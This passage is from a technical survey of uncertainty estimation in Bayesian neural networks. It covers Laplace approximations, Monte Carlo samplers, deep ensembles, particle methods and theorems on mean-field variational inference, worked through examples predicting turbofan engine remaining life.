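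Rodemann and colleagues estimate uncertainty without constructing a distribution over the weights. They add the network's own prediction for a new input to the training data, as if it were an observation, and calculate how the fit, the prior term and the curvature would change. They use these changes to estimate the posterior predictive density at that prediction. A low density indicates a wide distribution, because doubling a Gaussian's standard deviation halves its height at the centre. A version that needs less computation avoids refitting the network. The researchers report better calibration than classical Laplace approximations on a range of regression tasks. They also stress that the method needs no random draws, but the linearised Laplace approximation needs none either for regression with Gaussian noise.

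### Memory, training and prediction

The table compares the methods for a network with P weights, of which k are in the last layer. S is the number of draws for each prediction.

| Method | Numbers to store | Training | One prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heteroscedastic network | P | Ordinary | 1 pass |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2P | Ordinary steps with noisier gradients | S passes |
| Low-rank posterior | 2r × (rows + columns) per layer | As Bayes by Backprop | S passes |
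| IVON | 2P | Up to 23% longer than AdamW in the timed runs | S passes |
| MC dropout | P | Ordinary, with dropout | S passes |
| Linearised Laplace, full matrix | About P²/2 | Ordinary, then a backward pass per example and an inversion that grows with P³ | 1 pass, 1 gradient and a matrix product |
| Last-layer Laplace | P + about k²/2 | Ordinary, then an inversion that grows with k³ | 1 pass and a small matrix product |

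The last column may matter most for a monitor that runs on board an aircraft. The number of draws also affects the interval itself. If the drawn networks' predictions are roughly Gaussian, an epistemic standard deviation estimated from 10 draws has a random error of about 24%, while one estimated from 64 draws, the number Shen and colleagues used, has an error of about 9%. With few draws, the same engine can therefore get a noticeably different interval each time the software runs, even though neither the engine's condition nor the network has changed.

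## Drawing many networks: Monte Carlo sampling, deep ensembles and particle methods

A Gaussian around one set of trained weights leaves out networks elsewhere in weight space that fit the data equally well. The alternative is to collect many networks and average their predictions. Monte Carlo samplers are designed to draw these networks from the posterior, whereas deep ensembles train several networks independently and particle methods train a group of networks that interact.

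Markov chain Monte Carlo produces a sequence of weight settings, each a random modification of the last, that in the long run visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability. The oldest rule, published by Metropolis and colleagues in 1953, proposes a small random change to the weights. It accepts every move to a higher posterior density, and accepts a move to a lower one with probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old (½ for a move to half the density). The unknown p(D) cancels in this ratio. If the rule rejects a move, it counts the old weights again. The user discards the early part of the sequence, which still depends on the starting point, and averages the predictions of the rest. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) explains that the error of an average over n independent draws shrinks as 1/√n, however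 many weights there are. But successive draws in a chain resemble each other, so averaging a thousand of them may be only as accurate as averaging a few independent ones.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A random change to 187,000 weights almost always worsens the fit unless it is tiny, so the simple rule explores very slowly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to propose distant weights that still have a good chance of acceptance. Physicists introduced it in 1987, and Radford Neal later applied it to neural networks. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over a hilly surface. The position of the puck is the list of weights w, and the height of the surface is

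U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w),

so valleys are regions of high posterior density. Each weight also gets a momentum vᵢ, and the total energy is H = U(w) + ½Σvᵢ². One iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a new momentum for every weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Simulate the motion with L leapfrog steps of size η. Each step changes v by −(η/2)∇U(w), then w by ηv, then v again by −(η/2)∇U(w), with the gradient taken at the new weights.
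3. Accept the final weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). Otherwise keep the old weights and count them again.

Suppose the posterior of a single weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the potential energy is U(w) = w²/2 and its gradient is w. From w = 1 and v = 1, a leapfrog step of size 0.5 reduces v to 0.75, moves w to 1.375 and reduces v again to 0.41. The potential energy rises from 0.50 to 0.95, but the kinetic energy v²/2 falls from 0.50 to 0.08, so the total rises only from 1 to 1.03. The move is accepted with probability 97%, compared with 64% under the simple Metropolis rule.

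Exact motion would conserve the total energy, so every proposal would pass the test. The test corrects the error from simulating in finite steps. The first step must also draw fresh momentum, because otherwise the chain could never exceed its initial total energy.

In Neal's example, two weights that compensate for each other have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, so the posterior is a narrow diagonal ridge. In 25 leapfrog steps of size 0.25, the weights move from one end of the ridge to the other while oscillating slightly across it, and the proposal has an acceptance probability of 66%. Steps above about 0.45 make the simulation unstable because the ridge is narrow. Strong compensation between weights therefore slows the sampler, but it doesn't bias the intervals as it does under the mean-field approximation. A long trajectory eventually turns back towards its start, so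 the no-U-turn sampler, a popular variant, chooses the number of steps automatically.

The height U(w) contains a term for every training example, so each leapfrog step needs a gradient over the full dataset, whereas ordinary training takes a step after every small batch. Neal points out that a faster approximation, such as one based on a subset of the data, can guide the trajectory if the simulation stays reversible and preserves volume. But the acceptance test still needs the exact energy, and it will reject most proposals if the approximation is poor. Shahbaba and Moslemi (2026), in *Neural-Inspired Posterior Approximation (NIPA)*, identify these repeated evaluations over the whole dataset as the main bottleneck. They replace many of them with a second network that predicts the log posterior density from earlier evaluations, or with the stored value of a nearby draw, and use exact Hamiltonian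 steps in unfamiliar regions.

A chain also tends to stay near the peak where it started. The posterior from the discussion of variational inference has equal peaks at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The barrier between them is 11.8 units of energy high, and only about one trajectory in 130,000 starts with enough energy to cross it. A chain of ordinary length would therefore give a standard deviation of 1, while the whole posterior has a standard deviation of 5.1. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) accordingly still classes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a local sampler.

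Neal describes tempering, which helps trajectories move between separated peaks. It multiplies the momentum by a factor slightly above one at each step in the first half of the trajectory and divides it by the same factor at each step in the second half. In a two-dimensional example with well-separated peaks, 11% of tempered trajectories moved to the other peak and passed the acceptance test, while the standard method stayed trapped at one peak for a very long time. Tempering works less well if one peak is high and narrow and the other is low and broad, especially when there are many weights.

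When a chain misses a peak, its estimate of epistemic variance is affected only if the networks at that peak make different predictions from those it sampled. Many peaks are equivalent, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing its predictions. A layer of 16 units has about 2 × 10¹³ such orderings.

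### Langevin sampling on small batches

With a single leapfrog step per iteration, the Hamiltonian proposal becomes

w + (η²/2) g + ηz,

where g is the gradient of the log posterior and z is a list of independent standard Gaussian draws. This is a step of gradient ascent plus noise. The unadjusted Langevin algorithm accepts every such step without a test. Its draws therefore come from a distribution slightly different from the posterior, and running it longer does not remove the error. According to Fearnhead and colleagues, skipping the test only about halves the cost of an iteration, because computing the full gradient is still necessary.

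Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, saves more computation. It estimates g from a random batch of m of the N training examples, multiplying the batch's contribution by N/m. The estimate is right on average, but its error adds unwanted noise to the weights on top of the noise the method injects deliberately. The variance of the unwanted noise is proportional to η⁴ and that of the injected noise to η², so the unwanted noise is negligible by comparison when the step is small enough.

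The earlier example of a network that predicts the same life for every engine shows how small the step size η must be. With 10,000 training engines and a standard deviation of 10 flights between them, the posterior standard deviation of the prediction is 0.1 flights. With batches of 100 engines and η = 0.03, the sampler gives 0.18. With η = 0.01 it gives 0.11, but it needs nine times as many steps to move the same distance. With the full gradient, even η = 0.03 gives 0.10. Fearnhead and colleagues find the same pattern in a two-dimensional Gaussian example with batches of 1% of the data, where the sampler gets the mean right but makes the distribution too wide. Variational inference usually makes it too narrow.

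Computing every example's gradient once at trained weights ŵ can reduce the noise, because the sampler then uses the batch only to estimate how the gradient differs between ŵ and the current weights. Near ŵ, this cuts the variance from the order of N²/m to the order of N/m. Far from ŵ, the variance can exceed that of the simple estimate, so a chain that moves to another peak would lose the benefit.

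Stochastic-gradient samplers make most sense when computing time is limited. With the best choice of step size, the bound on their mean squared error shrinks only as n^(−2/3) with the number of steps n, compared with 1/n for exact sampling. A thousandfold increase in computation therefore reduces the bound by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. Fearnhead and colleagues also note that, on difficult problems, researchers have mostly judged these samplers by predictive accuracy on held-out data rather than by closeness to the posterior. The favourable results are therefore weaker evidence for an engineer who needs an uncertainty interval.

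### Samplers that start from trained networks

Random starting weights usually lie in regions of very low posterior probability, where chains can get stuck. A Bayesian deep ensemble avoids this by training several networks in the ordinary way to find peaks of the posterior, then running a short chain from each trained network to measure the spread around its peak. The first version, by Emanuel Sommer and colleagues in 2024, used the no-U-turn sampler, which often uses more than 90,000 gradient evaluations for warm-up alone.

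Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, replaced it with a sampler that moves through weight space at constant speed. If u is the direction of travel, a vector of length 1, the motion follows

dw = u dt,

du = (I − uuᵀ) [ ∇log p(w | D) dt / (P − 1) + κ dW ],

where P is the number of weights, dW is random noise and κ sets its strength. The factor I − uuᵀ removes any part of the change that points along u, so the gradient and the noise can turn the motion but never speed it up. In the limit of small steps, the draws come from the posterior.

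The procedure has three stages:

1. Train the networks, typically ten, from different random starts and stop each when its validation error stops improving.
2. Run 50,000 sampling steps from each to warm up and tune the sampler. The trained weights are not typical draws themselves, because in many dimensions almost all the probability lies some way from the peak.
3. Run another 10,000 steps and keep, for example, every tenth set of weights.

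Each step takes two gradients over the full dataset, so the amount of computation is predictable, unlike with the no-U-turn sampler. Sommer and colleagues report speedups of up to ten times over methods based on that sampler.

They omit the acceptance test deliberately. The energy error grows with the number of weights, so a sampler with a test must take smaller steps in larger networks to keep its acceptance rate up. They argue that the resulting slow movement causes more error than the test removes, through poor starting points and too few independent draws. They instead adjust the step size until the variance of the energy error per weight reaches a target, which they lower from 0.5 to 0.1 during the warm-up. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) studies versions that use batches of 256 examples instead of the full dataset. Its experiments on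 standard regression data use networks of about 700 weights, far fewer than the turbofan network has.

Starting chains from trained networks leaves one error that running them longer, within practical limits, will not correct. Each chain contributes the same number of draws, regardless of how much posterior probability the region around it holds. If one peak holds 90% of the probability and another 10%, but half the training runs end at each, the pooled draws give each peak 50%.

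Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that sampling now takes about as much computation as the initial training and should replace simpler approximations for many networks. They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network with a realistic amount of computation. The usual convergence checks don't help much. Comparing the chains' weights is uninformative, since reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but not its predictions. Comparing the chains' predictions can make them look faulty when they have correctly found networks that disagree.

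The other obstacle is the computation needed for prediction, since ten chains with 1,000 draws each require 10,000 passes through the network for every new input. Sommer and Rügamer recommend storing all the draws and then compressing them into a smaller set suited to the task, since estimating an average takes fewer draws than estimating the probability of a rare early failure.

### Deep ensembles

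A deep ensemble consists of M networks trained on the same data from different random starts. For remaining life, each is usually a heteroscedastic network with outputs μₘ(x) and σₘ²(x). The prediction is an equal mixture of the M Gaussians, whose mean and variance are

μ̄ = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ̄² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

This is the law of total variance again, with M trained networks in place of draws from the posterior. The first term estimates the aleatoric part and the second estimates the epistemic part.

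Suppose three networks predict means of 52, 49 and 34 flights for an engine, with standard deviations of 6, 7 and 11.

The mean is then 45 flights. The aleatoric variance of 68.7 and the epistemic variance of 62 sum to 130.7, which gives a standard deviation of 11.4 flights.

A Gaussian with this mean and variance has a 95% interval from 23 to 67 flights. But the mixture is lopsided because one network predicts a much earlier failure than the other two, and the mixture's central 95% interval runs from 18 to 62. The probability of failure before flight 23 is 5% under the mixture, twice what the Gaussian implies. Software that stores only the mean and variance cannot show this higher risk of early failure.

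Dividing by M rather than M − 1 also matters in small ensembles. If the networks' means were independent draws from some distribution, the epistemic term would on average be (M − 1)/M of that distribution's variance, which is a third too small for three networks and a tenth too small for ten.

Training and storage grow in proportion to the number of networks, M, but the networks can train in parallel, and a prediction takes only M passes. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) write in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that ensembles typically outperform Bayesian neural networks in practice. This is one reason researchers have tried to explain ensembles in Bayesian terms.

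### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

The usual explanation is that the ensemble's members settle at different peaks of the posterior, while a single Gaussian covers only one. *A benchmark study on reliable molecular supervised learning via Bayesian learning* (2020) attributes this analysis to Fort and colleagues, who interpret averaging the members' predictions as an approximation to the Bayesian average. In the example with peaks at −5 and 5, ten networks split equally between the peaks have a standard deviation of 5.0, close to the posterior's 5.1, while a Gaussian fitted to one peak has a standard deviation of 1.

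But an ensemble can also miss all the uncertainty around a single peak of the posterior. If the earlier constant prediction is fitted to only ten engines, the posterior standard deviation is 3.2 flights, but the squared error has a single minimum, at the average of the ten lives. Every member that trains to convergence predicts this average, so the ensemble's epistemic variance is zero. The spread of an ensemble measures how much the result of training depends on the random start, which can differ greatly from the uncertainty that remains given the data.

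The two failures are a reason to combine the methods. According to the molecular study, Wilson and Izmailov proposed fitting a variational distribution around each ensemble member. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) gives assumptions under which an ensemble is an approximate Bayesian method, and obtains a variational approximation by post-processing an ordinary ensemble.

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, make the comparison precise by treating all these methods as ways of choosing a distribution Q over weights that minimises

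E[ℓ(w)] + λ D(Q, p(w)),

where ℓ is the training loss, the mean E runs over Q, and D penalises departure from the prior. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, D the Kullback-Leibler divergence and λ = 1, this is the evidence lower bound with its sign reversed, and the best Q is the posterior. A plain ensemble has no penalty term, and then the best Q is no longer unique. If two settings of the weights have the same lowest loss, putting all the probability on one, or dividing it between them in any proportion, gives the same value. The random starts decide the proportions, and nothing in the objective favours the posterior's. Citing related work by Wild, Sommer and Rügamer conclude that an ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases, though they still recommend it as a strong baseline and a good start for sampling.

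Restoring the missing term repairs this. One way is to include the prior in each member's training loss and add Gaussian noise of the right size at each step, which turns the members into Langevin chains. Wild and colleagues also propose a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions through the similarity of pairs of draws. This penalty makes the members repel each other. They prove that the resulting ensemble approaches a unique optimum as the number of networks and the training time grow without limit. That optimum is generally not the Bayesian posterior, because the penalty is no longer the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

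Another repair adds noise to the data. For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, training draws exactly from the posterior if each member gets its own noisy copy of the outcomes and its own random draw from the prior, towards which the penalty pulls its weights. The randomised prior functions of Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer build on this fact. In the example with ten engines and a very wide prior, each member would fit the ten lives with added noise that has a standard deviation of 10 flights. The members' averages then vary with a standard deviation of 10/√10 = 3.2 flights, which is the posterior standard deviation. For nonlinear networks the result is only approximate.

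Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues take the opposite view, that ensembles already perform exact Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data. If any prior is allowed, the priors that give the training data the highest probability are those that put all their probability on weights with the highest possible likelihood. These weights all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the highest likelihood is one such distribution.

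The proof is correct, but it provides little information about how wide an interval should be. It holds for any distribution over the best-fitting weights, including one that puts all its probability on a single network. By this standard, one fully trained network with no epistemic variance is as Bayesian as an ensemble of ten. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe the learned prior as particularly strong because it allows only a handful of weight settings. In the ten-engine example, the prior would put all its probability on one value for the average life, and that value would be chosen using the data that the prior is supposed to precede.

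### Stein variational gradient descent

Stein variational gradient descent trains M networks together, in a way that pushes them apart. Each network is a particle with weights wᵢ, and a kernel k(wⱼ, wᵢ) measures how close two particles are. It is often exp(−‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖²/(2b²)), where b is the width of the kernel. At every iteration, each particle moves a small step in the direction

φ(wᵢ) = (1/M) Σⱼ [ k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ∇log p(wⱼ | D) + ∇k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ],

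where the gradients are with respect to wⱼ. The first term pulls particle i uphill along a weighted average of all the particles' gradients. The second pushes it away from nearby particles, so that they don't all end at the same peak. Among all directions in a family defined by the kernel, this one reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior fastest. With a single particle, the second term vanishes and the method becomes ordinary training with a penalty from the prior.

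In *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, Della Libera, Andreoli and colleagues (2024) applied the method to simulated turbofans. They chose it over Bayes by Backprop because it doesn't restrict the posterior to a fixed family, and over Hamiltonian Monte Carlo because it works with small batches and standard optimisers.

The spread still depends on choices unrelated to the data. Suppose the posterior of one weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With b = 1, the pull and the push on two particles balance at −0.74 and 0.74, giving a standard deviation of 0.74 instead of 1. The standard deviation is 0.52 with b = 0.5 and 0.90 with b = 2. More particles would reduce the error, but each is another network to train and store.

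In a large network, a kernel that is too narrow removes the interaction between particles. If two turbofan networks differ by 0.1 in every weight, the distance between them is 43, and a kernel with b = 1 is practically zero. Each network then trains independently, and the result is a deep ensemble. Practitioners usually avoid this by setting b from the typical distance between particles.

### Approximate Bayesian computation with subset simulation

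Apart from the simple Metropolis rule, all the methods above need gradients, and even that rule needs a formula for the likelihood. Approximate Bayesian computation needs neither. It draws weights from the prior, runs the network on the training inputs, and keeps the weights if the outputs fall within a chosen tolerance of the observed data. On its own this is impractical, because almost no draw from the prior fits. Subset simulation reaches the rare good weights through a series of easier targets:

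1. Draw a large number of weight settings from the prior and measure how far each network's outputs are from the data.
2. Keep the closest tenth, and set the tolerance to the largest distance among them.
3. Start a Markov chain from each survivor. Change its weights at random, and reject any change that takes the outputs outside the tolerance, until the original number is restored.
4. Repeat the selection with the new population until the tolerance is small enough.

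If one in a million draws from the prior is good enough, collecting 100,000 good draws directly would take about 100 billion runs of the network. Six rounds of subset simulation, each keeping a tenth of the draws, would take about 640,000 runs, although the resulting draws are correlated.

Fernández, Chiachío and colleagues used approximate Bayesian computation by subset simulation (ABC-SS) to predict the density of microcracks in carbon-fibre laminates under repeated loading (*Probabilistic Safety Assessment in Composite Materials using BNN by ABC-SS*, 2022). They argue that assuming a Gaussian form for the weights or the likelihood makes the estimated uncertainty rigid, and that working without gradients avoids numerical instability in training. They used 100,000 samples and a final tolerance of 0.025 on data scaled between 0 and 1. Their network has two hidden layers of five units and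 only 46 weights, including biases. Random changes to the weights become much less efficient as the number of weights grows, a problem that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to solve.

The tolerance plays the role of the noise variance in the likelihood, and the width of the interval depends on it. In the constant-life example, where engine lives have a standard deviation of 10 flights, suppose the distance is the root mean square error and the tolerance is 10.5 flights. The method then accepts any prediction within about 3.2 flights of the average life. With a wide prior, the accepted predictions have a standard deviation of about 1.8 flights, whether there are a thousand training engines or a million. As with MC dropout at a fixed rate, the epistemic uncertainty does not shrink as data accumulate unless the user tightens the tolerance.

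## What is proved for linear models: mean-field intervals too narrow in some directions and too wide in others

For linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior and its best mean-field approximation both have exact formulas, so one can compare their intervals at any input.

### Two weights worked in full

Suppose a linear model uses two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, to predict how far an engine's remaining life is from the average. Each reading is measured as a deviation from its average, and the prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, in units of ten flights. In the training data the readings always rise and fall together, with five engines at (1, 1) and five at (−1, −1). Individual lives vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 10 flights, and each weight has a prior variance of 1.95. The posterior variance of each weight is then 1, and the correlation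 between the weights is −0.95. The data from the ten engines determine the sum of the weights well but contain no information about their difference.

The best mean-field Gaussian has the same means as the posterior, so only its variances d₁ and d₂ remain to be found. If Σ is the posterior covariance matrix, the part of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that depends on them is

½ Σₚ [ dₚ (Σ⁻¹)ₚₚ − log dₚ ],

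where the sum runs over the weights. The first term penalises wide distributions, and the second keeps the variances from shrinking to zero. The minimum is at

dₚ = 1 / (Σ⁻¹)ₚₚ.

For two weights with unit variances and correlation ρ, this is 1 − ρ², or 0.0975 in the example. It is also the variance one weight would have if the other were known exactly.

At the input (x₁, x₂), the exact epistemic variance is x₁² + x₂² − 1.9x₁x₂, and the mean-field variance is 0.0975(x₁² + x₂²). The last column of the table gives the probability, under the exact posterior, that a nominal 95% mean-field interval contains the function value, the average life of engines with these readings.

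| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio | Exact standard deviation (flights) | Mean-field standard deviation (flights) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.195 | 1.95 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 99.4% |
| (1, −1) | 3.90 | 0.195 | 0.05 | 19.7 | 4.4 | 34% |

The interval is somewhat too wide at (1, 1), where the data lie, and far too narrow at (1, −1), where one reading is high and the other low, as might well happen with a new kind of damage. The two ratios average exactly one.

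An interval for the life of a single engine also includes the noise, which hides part of the error. Its coverage is 96% at (1, 1) and 67% at (1, −1).

Any mean-field Gaussian has the same variance, d₁ + d₂, at both inputs, because changing the sign of a reading does not change its square. Better optimisation therefore cannot reproduce the exact variances of 0.10 at (1, 1) and 3.90 at (1, −1). Changing the divergence would not solve the problem either. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that if the weights are correlated, a mean-field approximation can match at most one of three things: the variances of the individual weights, the diagonal of Σ⁻¹, or the determinant of Σ. The usual divergence matches the diagonal of Σ⁻¹. A divergence that averages over the posterior instead of over q would match the individual variances,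 but the predictive variance would then be 2 at both inputs, which is 20 times the exact value at (1, 1) and about half the exact value at (1, −1).

### Any number of weights

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, extend this analysis to linear models with any number of weights P. Their starting point is the set of principal directions of the posterior, which are perpendicular to each other and have variances δ₁ to δ_P. In the example these are the directions of (1, 1) and (1, −1), with variances of 0.05 and 1.95 per unit of length. They show that each mean-field variance is a weighted harmonic mean of these values:

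1/dₚ = Σ_q cₚ_q / δ_q,

where cₚ_q is the squared p-th component of the q-th direction, scaled to length one. For each weight, these shares add up to one. In the example they are all ½, and the harmonic mean of 0.05 and 1.95 is 0.0975.

The true variance of the weight is the arithmetic mean of the same values with the same shares, which here is 1. A harmonic mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so the mean-field variance of a weight is never too large. A harmonic mean is also never below the smallest value in it, so the mean-field variance in the direction where the posterior is narrowest is too large, or at best correct. If the prior has the same spread for every weight, as most priors do, this is the direction in which the training inputs vary most.

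The ratios of mean-field to exact variance along the P principal directions always average one. Odgers and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for this, but it follows from the formula for dₚ. The ratios add up to the sum of dₚ(Σ⁻¹)ₚₚ over the P weights, and each term in that sum is 1 because dₚ = 1/(Σ⁻¹)ₚₚ. So if the approximation is too narrow in many directions, it must be much too wide in a few others.

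Their main theorem concerns the average over the N training inputs. If S is the mean-field covariance, σ² the noise variance and τ² the prior variance of each weight, then

average mean-field variance − average exact variance = (σ² / (Nτ²)) (tr Σ − tr S),

where tr is the sum of the variances of the individual weights. The right-hand side is never negative, because no mean-field weight variance is too large. In the example, σ² is 1.026 and the first factor is 0.0526. The weight variances sum to 2 under the posterior and 0.195 under the approximation, so the excess is 0.0526 × 1.805 = 0.095, which is the difference between 0.195 and 0.10. Underestimating the variances of the weights and overestimating the variance at the training inputs are thus two sides of the same error.

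The excess comes from combinations of weights that the data leave undetermined. If the data determine every combination well, both averages are close to σ²P/N. This should not reassure an operator much, because the theorem covers only the average. Suppose there are 1,000 training engines, of which 990 have readings that move together and ten have readings at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The two averages differ by only about 1%, because ten engines are too few to affect them much. But for those ten, the exact standard deviation of the function value is 3.2 flights and the mean-field one is 0.45, so the nominal 95% mean-field interval has 22% coverage. With noise of 10 flights, the interval for a single engine's life still has 94% coverage, so the error matters most when the noise is small or when the operator needs the average life of a group.

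### More weights than the data can determine

The excess can become extreme when a model has many weights but the inputs vary in only one direction. Odgers and colleagues study inputs whose P components are all equal, as if P sensors measured the same thing. The data then determine only one combination of weights, and the other P − 1 keep their prior variance. Each mean-field variance is a harmonic mean of one small value and P − 1 copies of the prior variance. As P grows, the small value counts for less and the mean-field variance approaches the prior variance, as if there had been no training data.

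The next table extends the two-weight example in this way, using the same ten engines, noise and prior. The inputs keep the same length, so the exact answers do not change. "Familiar" inputs have equal readings, as in training, and "unfamiliar" inputs are perpendicular to them.

| Weights | Mean-field standard deviation at either input (flights) | Exact, familiar input (flights) | Exact, unfamiliar input (flights) |
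|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 19.7 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 19.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 19.7 |
| 1,024 | 19.4 | 3.2 | 19.7 |

With 1,024 weights, the interval is almost right for unfamiliar inputs and six times too wide for familiar ones. A monitor that used these intervals would be safe but nearly useless, because it would report as much uncertainty for an ordinary engine as for an unusual one.

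The return of the mean-field variance to the prior variance depends on the inputs keeping a fixed length as sensors are added, a condition that Odgers and colleagues use in their proof but do not state. If each added sensor carries the signal at full strength, the inputs get longer, and the mean-field variance of each weight settles below the prior variance. But the exact variance in the direction of the data keeps falling, so the ratio of the mean-field variance to the exact variance still grows without limit.

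Odgers and colleagues tested the one-direction case with 2 and 1,024 weights, averaging over 10,000 simulated datasets. With 1,024 weights, the mean-field prediction was almost identical to the prior's. On in-distribution test data, it had a far worse negative log-likelihood than the single best set of weights, which has no epistemic variance.

They also fitted a smooth curve with a weighted sum of fixed bump-shaped functions. This model is linear in its weights, so the exact posterior can still be computed. The exact intervals were very similar with 16 and 1,024 functions. The mean-field intervals were accurate with 16 but much too wide with 1,024.

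### Where the older account is right

The usual account is that mean-field inference simply underestimates uncertainty. Odgers and colleagues cite Turner and Sahani's *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (2011) as one source for it. In *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, Turner, Berkes and Sahani work out a case that resembles tracking slow wear, in which a hidden quantity equals λ times its previous value plus noise. If the approximation treats two successive values as independent, its variance is only 1 − λ² times the true variance. This fraction shrinks as the quantity changes more slowly, from 19% for λ = 0.9 to 0.2% for λ = 0.999.

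Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove for Gaussian posteriors in general that no mean-field variance exceeds the true variance of its weight. If any weights are correlated, at least one variance is too small, and so is the entropy, which measures the distribution's overall volume on a logarithmic scale. In the two-weight example, the mean-field ellipse has 31% of the area of the exact one.

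They also show that these two errors can differ greatly in size. If every pair of weights has a correlation of 0.9, then as the number of weights grows, each mean-field variance approaches a tenth of the true one, while the entropy error per weight approaches zero. For a Gaussian posterior, the total entropy error equals the divergence that variational inference minimises. A small divergence per weight is therefore poor evidence that the intervals have the right width.

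The proofs assume a Gaussian posterior. Margossian and Saul also fitted mean-field Gaussians to five posteriors from applied statistics and to a mixture of well-separated peaks. The fitted variances were too small on average in all six cases, but some individual variances were too large.

This is consistent with the newer theorems, because a prediction depends on a combination of weights. The older account is right about a single weight, such as the effect of temperature on wear. It is also right about predictions on average if the test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. But real sensor readings are strongly correlated, and for test inputs that resemble the training data, the average error has the opposite sign.

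### Cold posteriors

These results offer one explanation for a common practice. A cold posterior is a posterior artificially sharpened by a temperature T below one:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [ p(D | w) p(w) ]^(1/T).

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and as T approaches zero all the probability concentrates at the highest peak. Setting T = ½ counts every training example twice and squares the prior. In IVON, the large-scale variational optimiser, this corresponds to setting λ to twice the number of examples. Bayes' rule gives no reason to lower T, but Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that deep networks predicted held-out data better at temperatures well below one, and named this the cold posterior effect.

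Cooling a mean-field approximation to a linear model leaves the means unchanged and multiplies every variance by the temperature T. In the two-weight example, a temperature of 0.51 reduces the variance at (1, 1) from 0.195 to the exact value of 0.10. It also reduces the variance at (1, −1) to 0.10, but the exact value there is 3.90. Coverage of the nominal 95% interval at (1, −1) therefore falls from 34% to 25%. Correcting that interval would take a temperature of 20, which would make the variance at (1, 1) 39 times too large. With 1,024 weights, the right temperature is 0.027 for familiar inputs and 1.04 for unfamiliar ones.

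Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on regression datasets from the UCI repository, using linear models with 500 bump-shaped functions. They sorted each dataset by one feature and held out one end as the out-of-distribution test set. They then found the temperature that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones, under several distance measures and over 15 random splits. For in-distribution data, the best temperature was below one under every measure. For out-of-distribution data, it was always higher, and often above one.

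If the held-out engines used to tune the temperature come from the same fleet as the training engines, a low temperature will score best. It will also shrink the intervals for unfamiliar engines, where they may already be too narrow.

Many practitioners of variational inference instead reduce the weight of the prior penalty in the evidence lower bound. This is called tempering, and it sharpens the likelihood but leaves the prior unchanged. Odgers and colleagues prefer cooling for matching the exact predictions, because tempering also shifts the means.

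The mean-field explanation cannot account for every cold posterior, because Wenzel and colleagues sampled their networks by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes no mean-field approximation. Researchers have also suggested that the model itself is at fault. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors assume too much noise in carefully labelled data. They show that for Gaussian process regression, any temperature gives a valid posterior under a modified prior. If they are right about a particular dataset, cooling corrects the model, and the exact posterior at T = 1 is the wrong target. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributes the effect largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images. The mean-field explanation does fit one recent comparison on image classifiers. In *Prior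 Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) found a pronounced effect for mean-field methods and a weaker one for particle methods.

### From linear models to deep networks

The theorems apply exactly to some approximations for neural networks, including a mean-field approximation to the final layer alone, with the earlier layers fixed. They also apply exactly to the linearised Laplace approximation for regression when it keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. The derivatives g(x) then take the place of the inputs, and inverting the diagonal gives the same variances as the mean-field formula. On average over the training inputs, the diagonal version therefore gives intervals at least as wide as those from the full matrix. But even the full-matrix version only approximates the posterior of the real network.

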